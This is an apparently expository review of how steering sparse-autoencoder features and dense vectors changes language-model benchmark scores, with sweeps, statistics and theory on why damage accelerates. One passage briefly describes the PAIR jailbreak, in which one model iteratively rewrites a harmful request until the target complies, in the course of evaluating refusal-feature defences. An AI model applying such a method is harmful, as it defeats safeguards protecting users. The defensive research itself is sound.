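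Asking the same questions with and without the edit gives a more precise estimate of its effect, because the difficulty of each question largely cancels out. Suppose that on a test of 171 questions, an edit makes the model miss 20 it used to get right and answer correctly 10 it used to miss. Its score falls by 5.8 percentage points. The standard error of that change is 3.2 points when computed from the differences on each question, but would be about 5.3 if the two scores came from separate sets of questions. Even with the smaller error, the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 12.1, so the result is not enough to conclude that the edit did any harm.

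A sweep also raises the chance of a false positive. With 29 features at eight strengths other than zero, there are 232 comparisons with the unedited model. At the usual 5% level, about 12 would look significant even if no edit had any effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) handles such sweeps by fitting one statistical model to all conditions, with a term for the difficulty of each question, and then correcting for the number of comparisons.

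### Measurement traps

An edited model may drift toward one answer letter. If it always picks A, it scores about 25% on a balanced four-option test, but on an unbalanced one it can score higher or lower depending on how often A is correct. Farrell and colleagues found that a Gemma model chose A on 62% of questions after retraining without any SAE edit, up from 25% before.

Farrell and colleagues kept only the multiple-choice questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 biology questions for the older Gemma model. The filter ensures that the model knew the answers, but it fixes the starting score at 100%, so an edit can only lower the score. It also removes the questions that the model only half knew, which a weak edit would probably affect first.

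Scores can also be misleading when the scoring program cannot read an answer. Sprejer and colleagues counted answers without the required tag as wrong. This is reasonable for a user who needs a usable answer, but the score then doesn't distinguish a loss of knowledge from a failure to follow the format. Bhandari and Wade found that their scoring program had rejected correct GSM8K answers that ended in a bare number, and fixing it changed 1,644 answers from wrong to right. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, Gemma-2-2B scored 0% on GSM8K even before any edit, mostly because it ignored the required format. Since its score could not fall further, they also graded its answers more leniently. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and unreadable answers separately makes such problems visible.

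Sampled answers add noise as well. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Anthropic sampled ten answers per question and still saw fluctuations near a steering factor of zero. For single-letter answers, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the correct letter as the score, which removes this noise. Some researchers rescale the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 100%, which can hide damage. If an edited model gives the four letters a combined probability of only 2% and nonsense the other 98%, its rescaled score can still be perfect.

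Always taking the most probable token also removes the noise from random sampling, but Miller advises against it unless the model will be used that way, because it can change the score. For example, if a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between one third and 100%, random sampling gives an average score of 67%, while taking the most probable answer gives 75%.

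### Outputs that never finish

A strong edit can make a model write until it reaches the length limit, or stop before writing anything. An average that leaves out these failures may look good even when the model has almost stopped working. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. After a strong edit, it doesn't finish 40 of its answers, and 45 of the other 60 are right. Accuracy on the finished answers rises to 75%, but accuracy on all 100 questions falls to 45%.

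Bhandari and Wade ran into this problem with dense vectors. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 16-bit precision and in two quantized versions, which store the weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. One vector was meant to make the model's written reasoning longer or shorter, and they measured its effect as the median length of the answers that ended normally.

Pushing toward longer answers lengthened them gradually at first. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median length rose from 203 to 258 tokens as the coefficient went from 0 to 40, with almost no failures. At higher strengths, answers began to reach the 2,048-token limit, and eventually none ended normally. Pushing toward shorter answers reduced the length by only 12 to 30%, depending on the model, before the output suddenly became empty. Generation broke down at very different coefficients across models, just outside ±4 in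 Mistral-7B and beyond ±200 in Gemma-2-9B. Quantization hardly changed these thresholds.

The cliff also spoiled the comparison at equal effect. Where every answer failed, the program recorded a length of zero, which was often the largest change on the curve. The point at half of the maximum effect then fell on the cliff. The apparent loss in GSM8K accuracy averaged 8 points where fewer than 5% of answers failed at the neighbouring strengths, and 53 points where at least 30% failed.

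Bhandari and Wade responded by excluding every strength at which more than 10% of answers failed, and repeated the analysis with cutoffs of 5% and 25%. They applied the cutoff only when measuring length. For GSM8K, they kept every strength and counted unfinished answers as wrong. The cutoff made the results much more consistent, but it is a rough filter because each run had only about ten prompts per strength. With ten prompts, a strength passes the 10% cutoff if at most one answer fails, so a strength with a true failure rate of 20% would still pass more than a third of the time.

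Their other vector changed the sentiment of the text, and with it they could compare the losses in accuracy. When steering changed sentiment equally, it lowered GSM8K accuracy by 1.0 point less in the 8-bit models than in the 16-bit ones, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 points more. The interval lies entirely within the 3-point margin they had set in advance, which is better evidence of no difference than a non-significant result alone. For the 4-bit models, the interval was too wide to tell whether the loss differed. In one of them, Mistral-7B, GSM8K accuracy had already fallen from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, so each version of a model needs its own unedited baseline.

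### From a curve to a threshold

A threshold needs a stated rule. One such rule is "the lowest strength at which retention falls below 90%". Consider these invented results:

| Strength | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 100% | 100% | 98% | 82% | 50% |

The threshold lies somewhere between 4 and 6, and a straight line between those two points puts it at 5.0. A researcher can also fit a smooth curve to all the points, such as

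R(s) = 1 / (1 + (s/m)ʰ)

where s is the strength, m the strength at which half of the ability survives, and h the steepness of the fall. The values m = 8 and h = 5.3 match the table closely and put the threshold at 5.3. The difference between 5.0 and 5.3 comes only from the assumed shape of the curve. This curve can't rise above 100%, so it does not suit an edit that improves the score at low strengths. Positive and negative strengths need separate fits.

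Bootstrapping gives a 95% confidence interval for the threshold. The researcher resamples the questions with replacement, keeping each question's results at all strengths together, then refits the curve and records the threshold. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded thresholds form the interval. The interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for the spacing of the tested strengths. Nine evenly spaced factors from −20 to 20 are 5 apart, so a sweep over them can hardly distinguish a threshold of 6 from one of 9, however many questions it includes.

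### Testing whether two edits interact

To find out whether two edits do more harm together than their separate effects suggest, an experiment needs four runs on the same questions. Here is an invented example:

| | Without edit B | With edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Without edit A | 70% | 65% |
| With edit A | 66% | 50% |

Edit A costs 4 points and edit B costs 5, so without an interaction the two should cost 9. They cost 20, and the interaction is −11 points:

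interaction = both − A only − B only + neither = 50 − 66 − 65 + 70 = −11

The experiment by Sprejer and colleagues has this layout, with a prompt in place of the second edit. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.1% with neither the prompt nor the SAE edit, 66.2% with only the prompt, which asked for the behaviour, 46.3% with only the edit, and 52.9% with both. The prompt therefore added 2.1 points without the edit and 6.6 points with it, an interaction of +4.5 points. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the interaction is +4.2 points.

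The interaction is calculated from four scores, so it combines their errors. With one answer per question and four independent sets of 171 questions, its standard error would be about 7.5 points, so an interaction of 4.5 points could easily be due to chance. The real error is probably smaller, because all four runs use the same questions and average over 14 behaviours. One could estimate it by computing the interaction for each question and then resampling the questions.

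The measured interaction between two edits also depends on the scale. Suppose each edit alone reduces retention from 100% to 50%, and both together reduce it to 25%. In percentage points, the interaction is 25 − 50 − 50 + 100 = +25, which would suggest that each edit lessens the other's damage. In ratios, there is no interaction, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Researchers should choose the scale before looking at the data.

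Joint edits also move the residual stream further than single edits do. Two perpendicular edits of length 5 move it by √50, or about 7.1. If the damage grows faster than the length, the pair will do more harm than the two separate edits combined, even if the two features have no special relationship. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared joint edits with single edits at the same coefficient and with single edits at the same total length. In this example, the second comparison requires two more runs, each with one edit alone at length 7.1.

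## What happens to benchmark scores as one feature is pushed harder

In most sweeps that measured benchmark scores, the scores changed little while the edit was weak, then fell quickly over a narrow range of strengths. Most of the evidence comes from two studies published in 2024. Anthropic steered features of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a range of strengths where scores fell little. O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, and the model's MMLU score fell ten points at the setting they recommend. Their finer sweep of Llama 3.1 8B explains much of the apparent conflict between the two results.

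### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic took its 29 features from the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues. Most of them concern social bias or politics, such as age stereotypes, gender roles, racism and opposition to abortion, but a few concern other topics, such as refusal or Asian food. Anthropic used factors from −20 to 20, a range it calls arbitrary, and applied the edit to the whole prompt, including the question.

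MMLU accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Anthropic calls this range the "sweet spot" and was surprised to find the same one for all 29 features. Most of the features had a similar range on PubMedQA. Anthropic published both results as charts without a table of scores, so readers have to estimate from the curves how many points accuracy fell at steering factors of 10 or 20.

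Anthropic attributes the fluctuations near a factor of zero to sampling ten answers per question. If the model has an even chance of getting a question right, ten samples can give a score from 20% to 80%, but such errors average out over many questions. Over all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, they would typically shift the overall score by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Visible fluctuations therefore suggest that Anthropic used a much smaller set of questions, or that some were real effects of the edits. Anthropic could have missed a loss of one or two points inside the sweet spot.

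The 29 features may also agree partly because of the gaps between the factors. If Anthropic spaced the factors evenly, features with thresholds of 6 and 9 would look much the same.

### What a factor of 5 means

Anthropic describes the edit as adding a constant in the direction of the feature, which sounds like additive steering with a raw coefficient. For details, however, it refers to Templeton and colleagues, who clamped features at multiples of their maximum activation. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) lists the features and gives sample outputs but does not define the factor. Wu and colleagues read the study as using the same kind of clamp as Templeton and colleagues. This is the most likely interpretation, and it would mean that a factor of 5 holds a feature at five times its maximum activation.

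If so, Claude 3 Sonnet kept most of its MMLU accuracy with a feature at either five times or minus five times its highest recorded value. At such strengths, it hardly matters whether the edit was a clamp or an addition.

Durmus and colleagues asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while they steered a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it talked about women in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence. The text was still mostly fluent, but the model no longer did the task, and this kind of failure would also lower a benchmark score.

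### Side effects inside the sweet spot

An edit can change other behavior even when the MMLU curve is flat. Anthropic also ran BBQ, a question-answering test for nine kinds of social bias, at factors between −5 and 5. Raising the feature for gender bias awareness from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, but it also increased the age bias score by 13%. The feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed them by only 3.9%.

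Steering with a feature for neutrality or one for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. The neutrality feature also slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ, so a factor inside the sweet spot for MMLU can still lower accuracy on another test.

Prompts can have broad side effects too. Without editing any features, Durmus and colleagues prompted the model to take various positions on abortion and then asked it about immigration. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%, depending on the prompt.

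### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues report exact scores for their main feature, number 22373 in their SAE, at clamp values of 10 and 12. They recommend 10 as the best balance between safety and performance, and 12 where safety matters more. The refusal rates below come from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many disguised requests.

| | No edit | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
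|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 60.11% | 53.82% |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.33% | 90.65% | 96.02% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.03% | 40.63% | 68.36% |

The model's MMLU score fell much faster once the clamp passed 10. It dropped by an average of 1.0 point per unit up to 10 and 11.3 points per unit from 10 to 12.

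| | Points lost per unit, 0 to 10 | Points lost per unit, 10 to 12 | Retention at 10 | Retention at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.0 | 11.3 | 77% | 25% |
| GSM8K | 1.3 | 17.2 | 85% | 43% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.5 | 3.1 | 67% | 25% |

At a clamp of 12, the model had lost three quarters of its margin over guessing on TruthfulQA, the same share as on MMLU. The TruthfulQA score seems to hold up best in raw points, but the unedited model was only 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing on this version's true-or-false questions.

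Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 added only 5.4 percentage points to the refusal rate on unsafe WildGuard prompts, but it gave much more protection against a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies. PAIR succeeded 91% of the time without an edit, 82% at a clamp of 6, 70% at 8, 41% at 10 and 10% at 12. Most of the protection against PAIR therefore came at the same strengths as most of the harm.

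### Where the lost points went

The refusal feature lowered benchmark scores in O'Brien and colleagues' tests because the model gave more wrong answers. Refusing questions could also have lowered the scores, but they looked for refusals on the benchmarks and found none.

On MMLU, the steered model chose C far more often than any other letter, although each letter is correct about equally often. Its score of 36% is well above what always choosing C would give, so the model still used some of its knowledge, and the preference for C may have hidden more. That preference can't explain the loss on GSM8K, which has no answer letters, and the model also lost more than half of its ability there. In one GSM8K problem, an apartment building has 120 units and three quarters of them are occupied. The steered model answered that 270 units were empty, but the correct answer is 30.

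All 57 MMLU subjects lost accuracy at a clamp of 12. The losses ranged from 5 to 54 points.

| MMLU subject | No edit | Clamp 12 | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school world history | 81.4% | 27.0% | 54.4 | 4% |
| Econometrics | 52.6% | 25.4% | 27.2 | 2% |
| Miscellaneous | 79.6% | 57.1% | 22.5 | 59% |
| Anatomy | 63.0% | 50.4% | 12.6 | 67% |
| College mathematics | 35.0% | 30.0% | 5.0 | 50% |

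The model's score fell half as many points in econometrics as in world history, but ended up close to guessing in both. The score fell by the fewest points in college mathematics, mainly because it had little room to fall. That subject has only 100 questions, so the five-point drop could also be due to chance.

The three largest losses were all in high school history subjects, where many questions quote a long passage. The edit may do more harm when the model has to read more text. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, and the econometrics result suggests that passage length is at most part of the reason.

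Another experiment tested whether refusal features are unusually harmful by amplifying a feature for Western philosophy. This also lowered the benchmark scores, in some cases by more than amplifying the refusal feature did. The steered model named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles and answered a question about cancelling a mobile subscription with a discussion of Kant, though it could still say where the United Nations has its headquarters. This is only one comparison, but it is evidence against the idea that the losses are specific to safety features.

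Clamping a second refusal feature, number 20528, lowered benchmark scores less than clamping feature 22373 to the same value. At 12, Phi-3 Mini scored 57.5% on MMLU and 76.9% on GSM8K with feature 20528, compared with 36.0% and 35.6% with feature 22373. It also refused fewer unsafe prompts, 79% instead of 96%. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an analysis of SAE features and steering, asks whether each feature has its own sweet spot. These two features had different sweet spots in Phi-3 Mini, at least on the scale of clamp values.

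Multiplying feature 22373's activation by 100 barely changed the scores, but multiplying it by 250 lowered them substantially. O'Brien and colleagues list 43.70% for both MMLU and GSM8K at 250, and the identical figures may be a copying error. At 500, GSM8K was at 31.1% and MMLU at 1.8%. An MMLU score so far below guessing means the model had almost stopped giving valid answers. TruthfulQA was at 50.5% at a factor of 500 but back up to 62.6% at 1,000.

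### A finer sweep in Llama 3.1 8B

The study's most detailed figures come from the replication on Llama 3.1 8B, in which O'Brien and colleagues tested two refusal features separately. The "Refused" columns show the share of unsafe WildGuard prompts that the model refused.

| Clamp | Feature 22992: MMLU | GSM8K | Refused | Feature 28305: MMLU | GSM8K | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 68.0% | 78.9% | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% | 59.8% |
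| 0.5 | 67.6% | 81.4% | 62.7% | 67.6% | 83.3% | 63.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.1% | 80.7% | 66.3% | 66.8% | 83.9% | 67.5% |
| 1.5 | 66.2% | 79.0% | 70.2% | 65.6% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| 2.0 | 64.8% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 76.6% | 76.5% |
| 2.5 | 62.0% | 38.9% | 76.5% | 59.1% | 60.7% | 80.0% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 6.8% | 81.0% | 53.1% | 7.1% | 82.2% |
| 4.0 | 27.8% | 0.2% | 88.3% | 40.0% | 0.4% | 84.5% |

These figures show a usable range of strengths. With feature 28305 at 1.5, the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose by 13 percentage points, while its MMLU score fell by 2.4 points and its GSM8K score rose slightly. Increasing the strength from 2.0 to 3.0 cut the GSM8K score from 76.6% to 7.1%. Linear interpolation between the measured points puts the strength at which the model retains 90% of its original score between 1.9 and 2.2 for both features on both benchmarks. *Towards Understanding Steering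 Strength* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how the strength of activation steering changes next-token predictions, which may help explain such drops.

The small gains on GSM8K are probably real. All six scores at clamps of 1.5 or less were above the unedited 78.9%, and the largest gain was 5.1 points. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 problems, the standard error of such a difference would be about 1.5 points. The cause is unclear. A weak push could, for instance, make the model format its answers so that the scoring program reads them more reliably, without improving its arithmetic.

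The two features' effects on benchmark scores differ more when compared at the same refusal rate than at the same strength. Feature 22992 needed a strength of 2.5 to make the model refuse 76.5% of unsafe prompts, and the GSM8K score fell to 38.9% at that strength. Feature 28305 reached the same refusal rate at a strength of 2.0, with the GSM8K score still at 76.6%. The MMLU scores differed by only 1.4 points.

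A sweep on one benchmark can't show where scores on another will start to fall. With feature 22992 at 3.0, the model kept 76% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU but only 9% on GSM8K. Phi-3 Mini lost more on MMLU, keeping 25% there and 43% on GSM8K at a clamp of 12, although it seems natural for long written solutions to suffer first. Anthropic's sweet spot was measured on two multiple-choice tests, so the range could be narrower for long written solutions.

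At still higher strengths, the scores fell below what random guessing would achieve. With feature 22992 at strength 6, the model scored 3.7% on MMLU and 0% on TruthfulQA, yet the program that detects refusals counted 91% of unsafe prompts as refused. Because the model could hardly answer anything, that refusal rate is weak evidence of its safety.

### Whether the two studies agree

The two studies measure strength in different units, and O'Brien and colleagues don't give the maximum activation of feature 22373, which is needed to convert their clamp values to Anthropic's factors. If the maximum were 2, their recommended clamp of 10 would equal a factor of 5, at the edge of Anthropic's sweet spot. If it were 1, the clamp would equal a factor of 10, well outside the sweet spot. Anthropic's finding of little loss up to 5 may therefore not conflict with the ten-point loss that O'Brien and colleagues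 found at 10.

Feature 22373 has no exact scores between no edit and a clamp of 10, so the average loss of one MMLU point per unit could hide a long range in which the score barely changes. The retention curve R(s) passes through both MMLU values if its midpoint m is 11.0 and its steepness h is 12.6. It then gives a retention of about 98% at a clamp of 8 and falls to 90% at about 9.2. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit any two such points, so this shows only that a flat range is possible. The model lost 7.1 MMLU points when O'Brien and colleagues clamped this feature and feature 20528 together at 6, which is some evidence against a flat range that wide. The second feature may have caused some of that loss, but feature 22373 could also have begun to do harm well before a clamp of 9.

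Another possible reason is the size of the SAE. Anthropic's had about 34 million features, while Phi-3 Mini's had 24,576. A feature in a small SAE may combine several concepts, so pushing it disturbs more of the model. Both teams suggest that larger SAEs might allow more precise edits, but neither varied the size. A large SAE isn't necessary for a range with little loss, since the Llama model had such a range with a small SAE, but a large one could make the range wider.

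The studies also used different models, and neither separates the effect of the model from that of the other differences. Claude 3 Sonnet was a commercial model of undisclosed size, and Phi-3 Mini was small enough to run on a phone. Noise in Anthropic's scores is a less likely explanation, because a ten-point drop at a factor of 5 would probably have been visible on its charts.

The remaining difference is in how the teams chose their settings. Anthropic found the range in which MMLU held steady and measured the features' effects within it. O'Brien and colleagues looked for a clamp value that produced many refusals and accepted some loss. Their summary result for Llama uses feature 28305 at 2.5, where the model refused 80% of unsafe prompts but lost 8.9 points on MMLU and 18.2 on GSM8K. In their own sweep, a setting of 1.5 did much less damage and had a refusal rate of 73%. The two studies'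 curves have compatible shapes, and the practical disagreement is over whether a useful effect appears before the damage does. In Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama, much of the effect appeared first. In Phi-3 Mini, preliminary tests suggested that outputs mostly began to change only at clamp values above 10, when the losses were already large.

### Newer sweeps

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) tested several constant coefficients on Gemma-2-2B, using two sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. At a coefficient of 200, the model kept some of its accuracy. At 600, performance collapsed and the model wrote the word "Since" over and over. If the layer is comparable to the one that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in the same model, these coefficients are about 26% and 78% of the residual stream's average length.

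The best scores in that experiment came from an edit that started at a strength of 400 and weakened over the answer. It reached 52.2% on GSM8K at one rate of decay and 70.8% on SVAMP at a slightly faster rate. Slower decay gave lower scores on GSM8K, so the total amount of steering over a long answer may matter as well as its strength at any one token.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026) tested only one strength besides zero on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, a 2025 model. Steering three features separately at a strength of 2 lowered the GPQA score from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. On AIME, one feature left the score at 26.7%, and the others lowered it to 20.0% and 10.0%. If the test was the usual 30 problems, the largest drop was from eight correct answers to three. A single strength can't show whether the feature that did little harm was still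 in the range where scores stay flat, or whether the other two were already far past the point where scores start to fall.

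## Why damage is small at first and then grows quickly

Scores may barely change under weak edits and then drop sharply under stronger ones for several reasons, more than one of which may apply. Weak edits may hardly change the model's predictions, or later layers may cancel small disturbances. The benchmark can also create the pattern, because accuracy changes only when the model's answers change.

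### Loss that grows with the square of strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (ICML 2026), Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau develop a mathematical theory of steering strength using a simplified language model with no layers. The model stores one vector for each context and turns it into token scores with a single linear map. Steering adds α times a dense vector, which is the average vector of contexts that express a concept minus the average of contexts that don't.

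Their results depend on a number M(z) for each token z. It is the average log-probability of the token in the contexts that express the concept, minus its average log-probability in the others. Steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on M(z), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%:

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

For small α, the theorem on cross-entropy, the average loss in predicting the next token, is

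added loss ≈ ½ · V · α²

V is the variance of M(z) within each context, computed with the model's own probabilities as weights and then averaged over contexts according to how often they occur.

The proof uses the slope of the loss, which at any strength equals the average of M under the steered predictions minus its average under the true probabilities. A perfectly trained model predicts the true probabilities, so the slope is zero before steering. As strength increases, the slope rises at a rate equal to the variance of M, which can't be negative. The loss therefore rises as the strength moves away from zero in either direction, and doubling the strength of a weak edit roughly quadruples the added loss.

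V is zero if M is the same for every token, because the rescaling cancels a uniform change. V is also small where the model is nearly certain. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their values of M differ by 1. The variance is 0.16 if their probabilities are 80% and 20%, but only about 0.01 if they are 99% and 1%. A weak edit therefore does the most damage where several continuations are plausible and the edit shifts probability from some to others.

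### A numerical example

Suppose a vector for joy steers the model on the prompt "In the cold, water turns to", and only three next words are possible. M is 0 for "ice", 1 for "snowflakes" and 2 for "sparkles". V is then 0.118.

| Strength α | "ice" | "snowflakes" | "sparkles" | Added loss, exact | Added loss, ½Vα² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
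| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 3.13 | 0.94 |

The square law holds only for weak edits. At a strength of 2, the exact loss is more than twice the approximation. The formula has no threshold, but a plot of the exact losses would probably look flat at first and then rise steeply.

The probability of "snowflakes" rises to about 32% at a strength of 2.25 and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens behave this way. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M under the steered predictions, and that average rises with strength. Only the tokens with the highest M, here "sparkles", gain at every strength. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, so there can be a range of strengths where the model already favours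 the concept but its predictions have not yet collapsed onto a few words.

The benchmark losses of Llama 3.1 8B at first fit a square law, under which doubling the clamp quadruples the loss. When O'Brien and colleagues doubled the clamp from 1 to 2, the loss on MMLU became 3.6 times as large for one refusal feature and 3.8 times for the other. Doubling it from 2 to 4 made the loss 12.6 and 6.1 times as large. The first ratios are rough because the losses at a clamp of 1 were only about one point, and MMLU measures accuracy rather than cross-entropy. The later growth is clearly faster than the square law, though the exact loss in the example also grows about sixfold when the strength doubles from 2 to 4.

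### What normalization does at extreme strengths

In the simplified model, the loss never levels off. At high strengths in the example, each additional unit of α adds about 1.9 to it. Real transformers behave differently because they normalize the residual stream vector before each layer reads it, and once more before they predict a token. One common form is

N(h) = √n · h / ‖h‖

where n is the number of dimensions. The model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Normalization keeps the direction of the vector but discards its length.

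Two prompts might have the two-dimensional vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). Scaled to length 1, these are (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), so later layers can easily distinguish them. Adding 100 units of the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives (83, 61) and (81, 63). Scaled to length 1, these are (0.81, 0.59) and (0.79, 0.61), which are almost the same vector.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the output of a full transformer approaches one that depends only on the steering vector. The later layers can't reverse this because their inputs are normalized, so they can add only a limited amount, while αv grows without limit. The loss then levels off. On a multiple-choice test, such a model would give the same probabilities for A, B, C and D on every question. Its accuracy would be close to guessing if it still produced letters and lower if it didn't, as happened to Llama at the highest clamp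 values.

Normalization may also help explain why weak edits do so little. Suppose an edit is perpendicular to the residual stream vector and r times as long. After normalization, the original component keeps 1/√(1 + r²) of its size, which is 97% for an edit of 25%, 89% for 50%, 71% for 100%, and 45% for 200%. For weak edits, the loss again grows roughly with the square of the strength. This calculation covers only how much an edit dilutes the original signal, and the added direction can also do harm.

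### Tests and limits of the theory

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics, and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In all the models, the loss rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at high strengths. The probabilities of individual tokens also rose and fell as predicted, though when they steered early layers, the affected tokens often had little to do with the concept.

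These tests support the general shape of the curve, but they all used dense vectors, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave SAEs to future work. The square law probably does not depend on where the vector came from. In the simplified model, any direction changes the token scores in proportion to α, and the same proof works if M(z) stands for that change. Damage from an SAE decoder direction should therefore also follow a square law at first, with its own value of V.

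A bigger problem is the assumption of perfect training. The theorem relies on it to conclude that the slope is zero before steering, and so that steering "necessarily" does harm. A real model is not at the exact minimum of its loss on every kind of text, so a weak edit in one direction could lower the loss. This could happen more easily on a benchmark, which differs from the training text. Weak clamps slightly raised Llama's GSM8K score, which doesn't contradict the theorem but shows that its conclusion doesn't carry over to every test.

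The simplified data also differ greatly from real language, because each concept is a separate set of tokens and each context contains tokens from only one concept.

Cross-entropy can rise without lowering a benchmark score. In the example, an edit of strength 2 raises the loss by 0.53, but "ice" is still the most probable word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also ran MMLU for the concept of evil, and conclude that a stronger edit inevitably lowers that score too. This test covered only one concept, so it can't establish that every edit lowers accuracy, or that accuracy starts to fall as soon as the loss starts to rise.

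### Pushing activations away from familiar ones

A strong edit may also produce activations unlike any that the later layers handled in training. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that a model's normal activations lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. In their account, a small step along a steering direction stays close to this surface, but a large one leaves it, and the later layers then process the activation less reliably.

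They separate steering's effect on preference, the model's leaning toward the target concept, from its effect on utility, the model's ability to give a coherent and relevant answer. They measure both using two answers to the same prompt, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility is ln(u / (1 − u)), where u is the sum of those probabilities.

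Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 6% and 2%. Preference is ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.1, and utility is ln(0.08/0.92), or −2.4. If an edit swaps the two probabilities, preference becomes −1.1 and utility stays the same. If an edit instead cuts them to 0.6% and 0.2%, preference stays at 1.1 but utility falls to −4.8, because most of the two answers' original 8% has moved to other text.

Xu and colleagues model the harm with a decay factor. For positive strengths m, it is

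D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold. L sets how far the activation can move before the factor falls much, and p sets how fast the factor falls after that. Negative strengths have their own three values. Utility is βD(m) + b, where β and b are constants.

With m₊ = 0, L = 16 and p = 2, the factor is 0.97 at a strength of 0.5, 0.89 at 1, 0.64 at 2, 0.25 at 4 and 0.04 at 8. Near the peak, the drop in the factor is roughly proportional to the square of the strength, so this account and the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict nearly the same damage from weak edits. They differ on what causes the damage. If the cause is leaving the manifold, an edit that follows the manifold should do less harm than one of the same length that leaves it. If m₊ is not zero, a weak edit can improve utility slightly, which Xu and colleagues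 saw in some of their experiments.

One study tested dense vectors and two kinds of weight changes on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Utility peaked near zero strength, declined on both sides and eventually levelled off. The fitted curves explained at least 96% of the variation in utility for every combination of model, method and dataset.

Such close fits are weaker evidence than they seem because the utility formula has eight adjustable values, enough to match many smooth curves with a single peak. A harder test is to fit the curve on one set of examples and use it to predict the results on another. For steering vectors, the predicted utility curves explained at least 96% of the variation in 17 of 18 cases, but only 37% in the other. For weight changes in Qwen, several predictions were less accurate than the average of the new data.

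A vector's utility curve is thus fairly stable across examples, but its shape doesn't identify the cause. Xu and colleagues inferred D(m) from the outputs and did not measure how far the activations were from the manifold. They also did not test SAE features, and their measure of utility is not a benchmark score.

### Whether later layers correct small disturbances

If later layers actively correct small disturbances, there should be a range of strengths where the output changes even less than the square law predicts. Researchers call such a range an activation plateau. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) looked for plateaus by mixing the activations of two prompts, A and B, after the first layer:

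h(t) = (1 − t) · h_A + t · h_B

As t goes from 0 to 1, the input to the later layers moves in a straight line from one prompt to the other. In trained models, the output changed little at first, then quickly at a boundary. Most pairs of prompts had only one boundary between them, although hundreds or thousands of individual units switched sign along the way. Dissimilar prompts lay in different regions. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights had none.

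The effect of training suggests that the model learns the plateaus rather than having them just because it is large. If the same is true of SAE edits, larger models should have sharper thresholds. But the comparison may not hold, because the mixing experiment moves an activation toward that of another real prompt, while a strong SAE edit can move it toward activations that no prompt produces.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates an early-layer activation toward a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, then measures the change near the end of the model. It tests both directions that may represent features and several baselines, such as random directions. Models are more sensitive along some directions than others, so the width of the plateau depends on the direction.

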